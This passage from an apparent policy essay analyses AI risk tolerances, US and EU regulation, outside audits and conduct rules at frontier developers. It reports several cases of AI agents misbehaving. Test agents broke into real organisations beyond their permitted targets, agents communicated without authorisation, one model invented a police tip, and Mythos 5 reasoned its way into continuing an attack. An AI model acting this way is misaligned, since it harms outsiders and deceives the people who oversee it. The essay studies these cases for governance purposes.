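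The company still makes the most important choices. METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe the example's tiers or safeguards, so developers may adopt different ones. One company could set its tier at eight hours and another at 80. The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't fix its size or set a maximum probability of disaster. METR doesn't claim that its own sample policy would reduce risk to an acceptable level. The procedure resembles the one Campos and colleagues recommend, except that developers don't have to start from a stated likelihood and severity.

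It does have two advantages over a purely voluntary framework. The company has to explain its criteria to the European AI Office, whose staff can ask why it chose 80 hours. The company must also judge the overall risk as well as each hazard, so it can't ignore how small risks add up.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a serious incident. A company has two days if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. But the deadlines run from when a company learns of its model's involvement, so they wouldn't have included the week OpenAI took to connect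 the attack with its own agents.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

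New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a threshold of 100 people for "critical harm". The state then amended the act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 and proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS sees signs of a consensus among them that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

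| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Closely follows California |
| Main duty | Assess the risk and proceed only if it is acceptable | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models | Closely follows California |
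| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest acceptable probability | None | None | None |

The definition in California's SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than some companies' own definitions. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, whereas 51 are enough for SB 53. But the law sets a threshold only for severity. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched dangers, but they don't specify how likely a danger must be to count, or what likelihood is unacceptable. A company that accepts a 1 in 100 annual chance of an event that kills 51 people can comply, and so can one that accepts 1 in a million. Each must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk, but neither has to keep it below a particular level.

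Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. It described the bill's principle as "trust but verify" and welcomed the use of disclosure instead of detailed technical rules. Disclosure helps outsiders only if they can check what the company discloses. A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one.

Anthropic's documents suggest that companies notice this. The company wrote a "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. The critic Nathan Calvin called the framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz summarises the defence given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a need for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want while the science is unsettled, but the state can enforce little if a company keeps its firmest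 promises out of its legal document.

The high figure causes a different problem when it is used to decide which incidents a company must report. A regulator that hears only about disasters can't learn from near misses, which are the best available evidence on how often safeguards fail. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that any reasonable person would want a company to report such an event, yet the figures alone wouldn't require it. SB 53 has other grounds for reporting, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but these also have conditions. LawAI notes recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

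### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law that used almost the same figures for a different purpose. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

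Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each company periodically. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The law would also override some state laws, including parts of California's.

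Critics had several objections to the bar for blocking a model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable $900 million loss would fall short of it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the list of dangers leaves out fraud and other harms. Calvin, one of several readers whose reactions Mowshowitz collects in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was more concerned with what the government would have to prove. The head of the agency would need to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give that finding no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer.

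The requirement that the risk be imminent matters more than the figures. A model with a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people two years from now would add 500 expected deaths, but a judge could easily find that the danger wasn't imminent. A model about to cause an accident injuring 51 people would qualify. The requirement works worst for loss of control, because a government that waits until an AI system is about to escape may have no time to go to court.

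Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that the figures came directly from California law and that a model below them would still be subject to liability and the government's other powers. He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse. CNA reports that the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill. He agreed that limiting emergency powers might make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

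A clear bar can also make a law easier to enforce. A judge can decide whether an attack on a hospital network would hurt more than 50 people, but would struggle to decide whether a model is "unsafe", and a company could appeal for years against an order based on that word. In Anthropic's draft, however, only the severity is clear. Lawyers would still fight over what "foreseeable" and "imminent" mean, and the judge would have to decide. A bar that specified a probability and a period, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance within the next year, would be clearer and could also be much lower.

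Copying the figures from California's SB 53 does not show that they are right. SB 53 uses them to determine which dangers a company has to write about, so a mistake there means some paperwork, whereas the draft bill uses them to determine when a government may step in, and a mistake could lead to deaths. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to review the figures, and that they must not be so high that the government never uses its power when it needs to.

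Mowshowitz would have the government halt a model first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick challenge in court. The same reasoning supports making a training run easier to pause than to restart. The draft could have set a low bar for suspending a model for a few days and a higher one for extending the suspension, which would also have limited what a hostile official could do to a company.

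Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Bullock considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft on emergency shutdowns and on officials' power to write detailed rules. He also credits Anthropic's draft with improvements, including better access to information for evaluators, who would work with a company on a continuing basis. Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, welcomes the provision that lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so a law that covered only public releases would have missed them.

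Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, found the draft weaker than some existing state laws in its reporting deadlines and the types of risk it covers. Anthropic had argued in June that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal system. Cimino promised to revise the draft's language on state powers. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, some states would lose existing rules, and the government might rarely be able to use the federal power that replaced them.

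### What METR could check at Anthropic

A legal tolerance would do little if the only evidence of compliance were the company's own estimate. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). METR compared the public version with a private one, interviewed employees and examined internal data over about 11 weeks.

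METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had said they hadn't. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself explained much of the speed-up.

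These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The disagreement about the threshold still matters because crossing it brings new obligations. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR had reached this less convenient conclusion first, but its review may not have caused the change, since Anthropic gave different reasons.

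The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could increase the risk under review. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

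Access also varies between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto can look open by allowing a favourable review, so the test of its openness is how it responds to a damaging one. Anthropic let METR publish its findings on automated research, which were at least awkward for a company about to sell shares.

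Reviews can also improve the documents they cover. In May, after reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines it had anticipated.

METR and Anthropic both called the risk "low". Even with full access, METR could not have determined whether the risk was within Anthropic's tolerance, because Anthropic has never stated what level of risk it would tolerate.

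### Auditors and the White House accord

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. A legal requirement to audit every developer would need many more evaluators, and somebody would have to pay them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an audit, so it leaves open who would pay for one.

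Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Developers could still choose a lenient evaluator. If one firm objects to a fifth of the models it examines and another objects to none, a developer can hire the second at the same price. Bullock criticised the draft for not requiring government licences for evaluators, and expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". A regulator could assign evaluators to companies and collect the fees itself, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing the company it examined.

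The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but nobody can enforce it in court. Mother Jones compares the administration's trust in self-regulation with the approach to banks before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

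The accord could still have some effect. A board committee gives worried employees someone to approach, and a company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would have to explain itself to investors. But unless the companies publish a tolerance, an auditor can confirm only that they followed their own procedures, not that they kept the risk low enough.

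## Strict conduct rules and zero tolerance

Conduct rules forbid or require specific acts, whatever the expected benefit. A developer needs such rules alongside its risk limits. An auditor can check whether a company's staff lied about a test or broke into someone's computer, even without being able to tell whether the company's risk is low enough. In 2026, several developers' models did things that would have been serious misconduct by an employee.

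### Forbidding an act or limiting an outcome

A tolerance caps the probability of an outcome, and a company can stay below the cap however it likes, whereas a conduct rule applies to the act itself. Suppose a researcher wants to test a new model on a hospital's network without asking the hospital. She puts the chance of harming a patient at 1 in a million, and the results could help protect thousands of other hospitals. A tolerance might allow the test, but a rule against unauthorised access forbids it because the hospital hasn't agreed and the researcher, who wants the results, is a poor judge of the danger.

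A conduct breach can be serious even when the expected harm is tiny. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although it had seen nobody. A tolerance for catastrophic risk would not cover this, but any company would discipline an employee who invented evidence for the police. Conversely, a company whose staff obey every rule can still build a model that makes a deadly attack more likely.

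A rule against false statements about safety is important because regulators and customers rely on the company's account of its own tests. A rule against retaliation protects the employees who are most likely to notice a false statement. In research, a developer can forbid staff to enter other organisations' systems without permission and can restrict how they train models. Anthropic, for example, tries not to train models on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, because this could teach them to hide their real reasoning. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that the company did so by accident in some training runs.

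A developer can prohibit a model from some behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon, whatever the user's instructions. An employee can read such a rule and keep it every time, but a model has to be trained to follow it, and training makes breaches rarer without guaranteeing that they stop. Anthropic tested several models on a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how worrying these rates are, because it has doubts about its test. But they show that testing a model against an absolute rule gives a probability of a breach, and the developer still has to decide what probability is low enough.

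### What "zero tolerance" can promise

Companies often describe their strictest rules as "zero tolerance". The phrase can mean that no breach is acceptable, that the company will act on every breach it finds, or that no breach will occur. A company can promise the first two because it decides what it accepts and how it responds, but it can't promise that no breach will occur, because that depends on all its employees and users, and on models that don't always follow instructions.

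In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic wanted "zero tolerance" for people trying to make biological weapons with its models, and accepted that this meant blocking many harmless requests. He wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models.

Even a very strict company needs a numerical risk tolerance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a million conversations about biology include 100 from people who want a weapon. A loose filter blocks 90 of those 100, along with 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 1,000. A stricter filter blocks 99 of the 100, but also 2% of the harmless conversations, or about 20,000. The only filter certain to stop all 100 would block every conversation about biology. A company that keeps serving biologists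 has therefore accepted some chance of a miss, even if it would describe any miss as unacceptable.

The conduct row of the imaginary developer's risk appetite statement sets a limit of zero confirmed breaches. This works as a statement that no breach is acceptable. But if the board also judges the general counsel by the number of confirmed breaches, the general counsel has a reason not to confirm any. The board could avoid this by also measuring how long breaches go unreported.

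### How punishment affects reporting

A company can act only on the breaches it knows about, and it learns of many of them from the people who committed them. Suppose staff at the imaginary developer accidentally break a safety rule 50 times a year, and report 80% of these breaches when the company responds by fixing the cause. The company then announces that it will dismiss anyone who breaks the rule. The table below shows one possible result.

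| Policy | Breaches | Reported | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Dismiss the person responsible | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Suppose staff take more care under a new zero-tolerance policy, so breaches fall from 50 to 30, but the share they report falls from 80% to 20%. Managers see reports drop by 85%, from 40 to 6, and may conclude that the policy is a success, even though unreported breaches have risen from 10 to 24. Staff would have to report at least 20 of the 30 breaches to keep the unreported number from rising.

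Dismissal might still be the better policy for a breach that does all its harm at once, since a report would come too late to help. It is a bad policy for a breach like leaving a test network poorly sealed, where an early report lets the company prevent the next accident.

A company can act on every breach without punishing everyone involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which people examine a failure to find its causes rather than to assign blame. A developer could combine this with dismissal for anyone who deliberately breaks a rule or hides a breach. An engineer who accidentally left a network open would then keep their job if they reported it within the hour, but lose it if they deleted the records.

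Warnings also get lost for reasons other than fear. In a letter to Amodei, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed its agents communicating without authorisation in late May. The team did not pass on how significant this was, and the agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks later. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so some of those tasks stayed in use too long. People in both companies had the information and misjudged it. Clearer criteria for when to pass a warning on would probably have helped more than harsher penalties.

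Staff may also judge whether it is safe to report a problem by how a company treats its critics. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson argued that specific rules and new laws were not enough, and that people needed to talk about culture. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, because a company may have to dismiss people who break other rules. But colleagues who don't know the reason may decide to keep quiet, so a company that forbids retaliation should have someone independent review such dismissals.

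### Small chances of breaking an absolute rule

People often don't know whether an act would break a rule. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) give the example of a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody can tell whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, shooting him may be justified, but if he has no idea of the danger, it would break an absolute rule against intentionally killing an innocent person.

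One response is to forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. Treating other rules the same way would forbid almost every action. A developer with an absolute rule against unauthorised access could never test whether a model can hack, because it can't be completely certain that a test network is sealed.

Alternatively, the rule could forbid an act only if the chance of a breach exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers are about to cause separate avalanches. Each has a 4% chance of being innocent, so the rule allows shooting either one. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96<sup>2</sup>, or 7.84%. The rule therefore allows each shot on its own but seems to forbid taking both, even though that involves only the two permitted shots.

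Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend such rules against this objection in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008). They appeal to individualism, the idea that a rule against killing protects each person separately. On this view, the shooter should consider the probability that each skier is innocent, not the probability that at least one of them is. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being wronged, and neither has a stronger complaint because the other is also in danger. Both shots are then allowed, which removes the contradiction.

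This answer fits a rule that protects individuals, but it is too permissive for an organisation that acts thousands of times. If a developer ran 100 tests, each with a 4% chance of breaking into a different outside company, no company would face more than a 4% risk. The developer would still have a 98% chance of breaking into at least one, and would break into four on average. The developer therefore needs a limit on the risk to each outsider and another on the total risk, which is a tolerance.

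Anthropic's own tests show how a small risk per run can add up. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model broke into an outside organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, far below any threshold a philosopher would suggest for a single act. But if every run carried that risk independently, at least one break-in would have been almost certain, and keeping the chance of any break-in below 5% would have required a risk of no more than about 1 in 2.7 million per run. The runs weren't fully independent, because four of the six used the same exercise and hit the same company, but a developer that judged each run separately would still have missed most of the danger.

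### Tests that reached real organisations

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began the review and stopped all its hacking tests. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

In August, Anthropic realised that its search had missed some records and then found a fourth incident, from January. It widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The table below combines its accounts with details from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

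| Claude model | What it did | What it made of its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's personal information, after trying eight times to abandon the task | Almost never considered that the owner might be an unrelated outsider |
| Opus 4.7 | Entered a company's systems and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
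| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Insisted that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
| Unreleased research model | Entered a company's systems after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and said it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a mistake in setting up the exercises, which came from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the tester involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A developer therefore leaves a large gap if it enforces conduct rules on its own staff but not on outside testers.

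The Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent evaluation organisation, revealed in September that OpenAI agents had also hacked US and Australian government websites. The same article describes agents interacting with American government sites "in unexpected ways". These descriptions suggest very different degrees of misconduct, so a company that has to report breaches of a rule needs to define the prohibited act precisely enough to tell which description applies.

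On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents, including the false police tip. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called the same events "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, and officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. Both descriptions can be accurate, because conduct can be unauthorised and fraudulent even when it does little harm.

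### When an agent breaks the rule unasked

Nobody at Anthropic ordered a break-in at a real company or knew that one was happening. If the company's rule forbids staff from deliberately entering other people's systems, no employee broke it. Criminal law often requires intent too, and the main American statute on computer crime mostly does. But Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a complaint, and that companies which use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire". American prosecutors have more discretion than this implies, but victims can also sue.

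There are good reasons to attribute the acts to the company anyway. Anthropic chose the models, removed some of their usual safeguards, told them to attack something and wanted the results. An employer usually has to compensate outsiders for harm an employee does in the course of their work, even if it forbade the act. The case is stronger for a model, which has no job to lose and no money to pay damages, so the victim could only seek compensation from the company.

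This view treats careful and careless companies alike, but developers have to test dangerous abilities before release, and some accidents will happen however well they prepare. It helps to separate compensation from blame. A developer could pay for any damage its agents do, whether or not it was at fault, and treat the event as misconduct only if people failed to take the precautions its rules required.

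A rule of this kind requires an act, such as checking that the network is sealed before a test starts, so a company can keep it every time. Nobody can guarantee an outcome, such as that a company's agents will never enter another organisation's systems. Anthropic moved towards rules that require acts after the incidents. In August, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to verify the network before each evaluation, confirm that the exercise can be solved, state which targets are permitted and monitor the model continuously.

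Anthropic also wants testers to state the model's boundaries as instructions, not descriptions. A model that is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a connection may treat the internet as part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has set up the network incorrectly.

By this standard, Anthropic was partly at fault. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It had also seen reckless behaviour before, when an earlier model, Mythos Preview, searched for users' credentials. Anthropic hadn't anticipated this particular combination of a false statement about the internet and an exercise with no permitted solution, but future developers will find it harder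 to say they were surprised. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, concluded that the two disclosures within nine days in July did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Anthropic at first blamed mostly the setup. It described the incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a model failing to behave as its developer intends), and stressed that the models had used an open connection. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, which suggests more deliberate behaviour than Anthropic described. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals".

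Critics object that a model is itself defective if it attacks strangers whenever somebody makes a mistake with a network. Casar pointed out that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing its software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then found reasons to reject that conclusion. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't released the records outsiders would need to check its account. Members of Congress had asked in August about "any potential negligence", according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026), a press release from his office.

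Anthropic's later research mostly supports the critics. On 31 August, the company said that the incidents were not only operational issues. On 9 September, it withdrew its July reading, admitting that the models' statements about their beliefs were not enough to support such strong claims about what they believed. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

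The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it in similar tests.

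An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute also suggests that misconfiguration is not the full explanation. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions online. As of September, Anthropic had not finished analysing the case.

The letter's wording about "misaligned goals" may still be literally defensible, because Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise it was given or tried to hide what it had done. But a reader could easily conclude from the letter that the models had behaved properly, which Anthropic's own investigation contradicts. A rule against false safety statements should therefore also cover statements that mislead by omission.

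Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to Calvin, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Mowshowitz interprets Amodei's reply as meaning that the right number of such mistakes isn't zero. That is fair for honest mistakes, since a company that waited for certainty would tell victims and regulators too late. Anthropic published its July account a week after starting its review and withdrew the central claim 41 days later. To be both fast and truthful, a developer could label early explanations as provisional and set a deadline for confirming or correcting them.

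## Whether one catastrophic tolerance can coexist with aggressive research

A developer can pursue aggressive research while keeping a fixed tolerance for catastrophe and strict conduct rules, without contradicting itself. The conduct rules exclude some projects, and the tolerance caps the combined risk of those that remain. The developer then makes what economists call a constrained choice, pursuing the most valuable research it can find within those limits.

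### Three projects and one limit

Suppose a developer allows all its work combined to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. It is considering three projects, whose value its managers have scored in arbitrary units.

| Project | Value | Added chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 in a million |
| B | 30 | 4 in 100,000 |
| C | 60 | 2 in 10,000 |

Projects A and B together add a risk of 4.1 in 100,000, less than half of the tolerance, and are worth 40. Project C is worth more than A and B combined, but it would exceed the tolerance by itself. The developer therefore pursues A and B but not C.

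Its engineers then find safeguards that cut C's risk to 5 in 100,000. Together the three projects now add 9.1 in 100,000, which is within the tolerance, so the developer can pursue all of them and raise the total value from 40 to 100. It can't pursue C without the safeguards, so it should be willing to pay up to 60 for them. A fixed tolerance can therefore give an ambitious company a strong reason to invest in safety.

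The margin is thin, however, because A and B leave room for only 5.9 in 100,000. The developer breaks its tolerance if C's true risk is more than 18% above the estimate. If the true risk is three times the estimate, C adds 15 in 100,000 and the total is almost twice the limit. A developer that suspected all its true risks were three times its estimates could approve only A, because even B might add 12 in 100,000. It would give up 90 of the 100 units of value because it couldn't measure the risk well enough.

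None of this limits the developer's willingness to fail, since a failed project doesn't use up any of its tolerance for catastrophe. The conduct rules also apply separately, so the developer would have to reject a fourth project that broke one, even if the project were worth 200 and added almost no catastrophic risk.

### Capping the risk or weighing it

Instead of setting a cap, the developer could assign a numerical loss to a catastrophe and approve every project whose value exceeds its expected harm. If that loss is 100,000 units, project C without safeguards has an expected harm of 20, which is less than its value of 60. All three projects go ahead, with a combined risk of 2.41 in 10,000.

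This rule gives the developer less reason to buy safeguards. A safeguard that cuts C's risk to 5 in 100,000 reduces expected harm by 15, so the developer would not pay 20 for it. The developer would pay under the cap, because C would still be worth 40 after that expense.

The acceptable risk also grows with the promise of the research. A project worth 60 could carry a risk of up to 6 in 10,000, and one worth 600 could carry 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the cap. Managers who believe their next model will cure cancer could justify almost any risk this way. They would also choose the figure used for the cost of a catastrophe.

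Weighing benefits against risks has one advantage, which is that it counts the harm of blocking a project. If project C would cure cancer, people would die because of a cap that blocked it, which is why Koessler and colleagues would let large benefits justify a higher threshold. But a public body has a better claim than the company to decide that the benefits justify raising the cap.

Combining aggressive research with one catastrophic tolerance works only if the developer can separate its research from catastrophic risk, estimate that risk in time, and keep to the limit when doing so is expensive. In 2026, there was evidence against all three conditions.

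### Danger that begins before release

The catastrophic tolerance has to cover training and internal use as well as release, because models can be dangerous before they are released. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. If models were dangerous only after release, it would be easy to separate aggressive research from the tolerance, since researchers could build whatever they liked and someone else would decide what to release.

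*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a similar swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no method for this forecast. But the harmless incident would have needed only a more capable model to become disastrous, and developers are trying to build more capable models.

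Sometimes the ability that researchers want is itself the hazard, as with a model that automates AI research. Its developer cannot block the dangerous ability to build better AI without removing what makes the model useful, whereas the developer of a model for biologists can try to block help with weapons and keep the drug discovery.

Google DeepMind is already getting commercial value from that ability. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, was behind the recent jump in its models' capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he promised to keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) points out that he didn't disclose how much self-improvement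 had contributed. His remarks don't mean that Google's models can develop their successors unaided, but without a figure, outsiders can't tell how close the process is to escaping human oversight.

Developers can still separate some of the risk from the research by giving people access in stages. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In between, it offered them to a limited set of partners to strengthen their defences against hackers. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing this. The delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before attackers could use similar models. It did less to reduce the risk of theft or loss of control, because Anthropic had the models throughout those four months.

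Anthropic is now testing a 14-day delay between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic may still use the model for security and safety research during that time, if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Anthropic would have to decide which research counts as safety research, which is at least as hard here as in its figures for safety spending.

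Another reply to the problem of separation is that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or hack to any significant degree. Learning about alignment from them would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine.

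This is a good argument against banning all work on capable models, since the developer in the example might need such work to find the safeguards for project C. But it supports only studying existing models. If it also supported building the next one, a developer could repeat it for every new generation. Amodei himself uses it to argue for slowing down, so that researchers have an extra year or two with models below the critical level.

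Separation is therefore possible for much of the risk from misuse, because the developer can restrict who uses a model and for what. It is much harder for research into AI that improves itself. A developer with a fixed tolerance may have to treat that research as its own project C and postpone it until better safeguards exist.

### Getting the estimate in time

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he also wrote that present models posed a low risk, and that his worry was superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement.

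A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, around 100 times the tolerance in the example. The estimate is one person's opinion about the whole industry, so no company can compare it directly with its own limit. Hubinger also places nearly all the danger in models that don't exist yet. If he is right, a developer's risk estimates could stay well within its tolerance until it trained a model that exceeded the limit. The developer would need to estimate that model's risk before training it.

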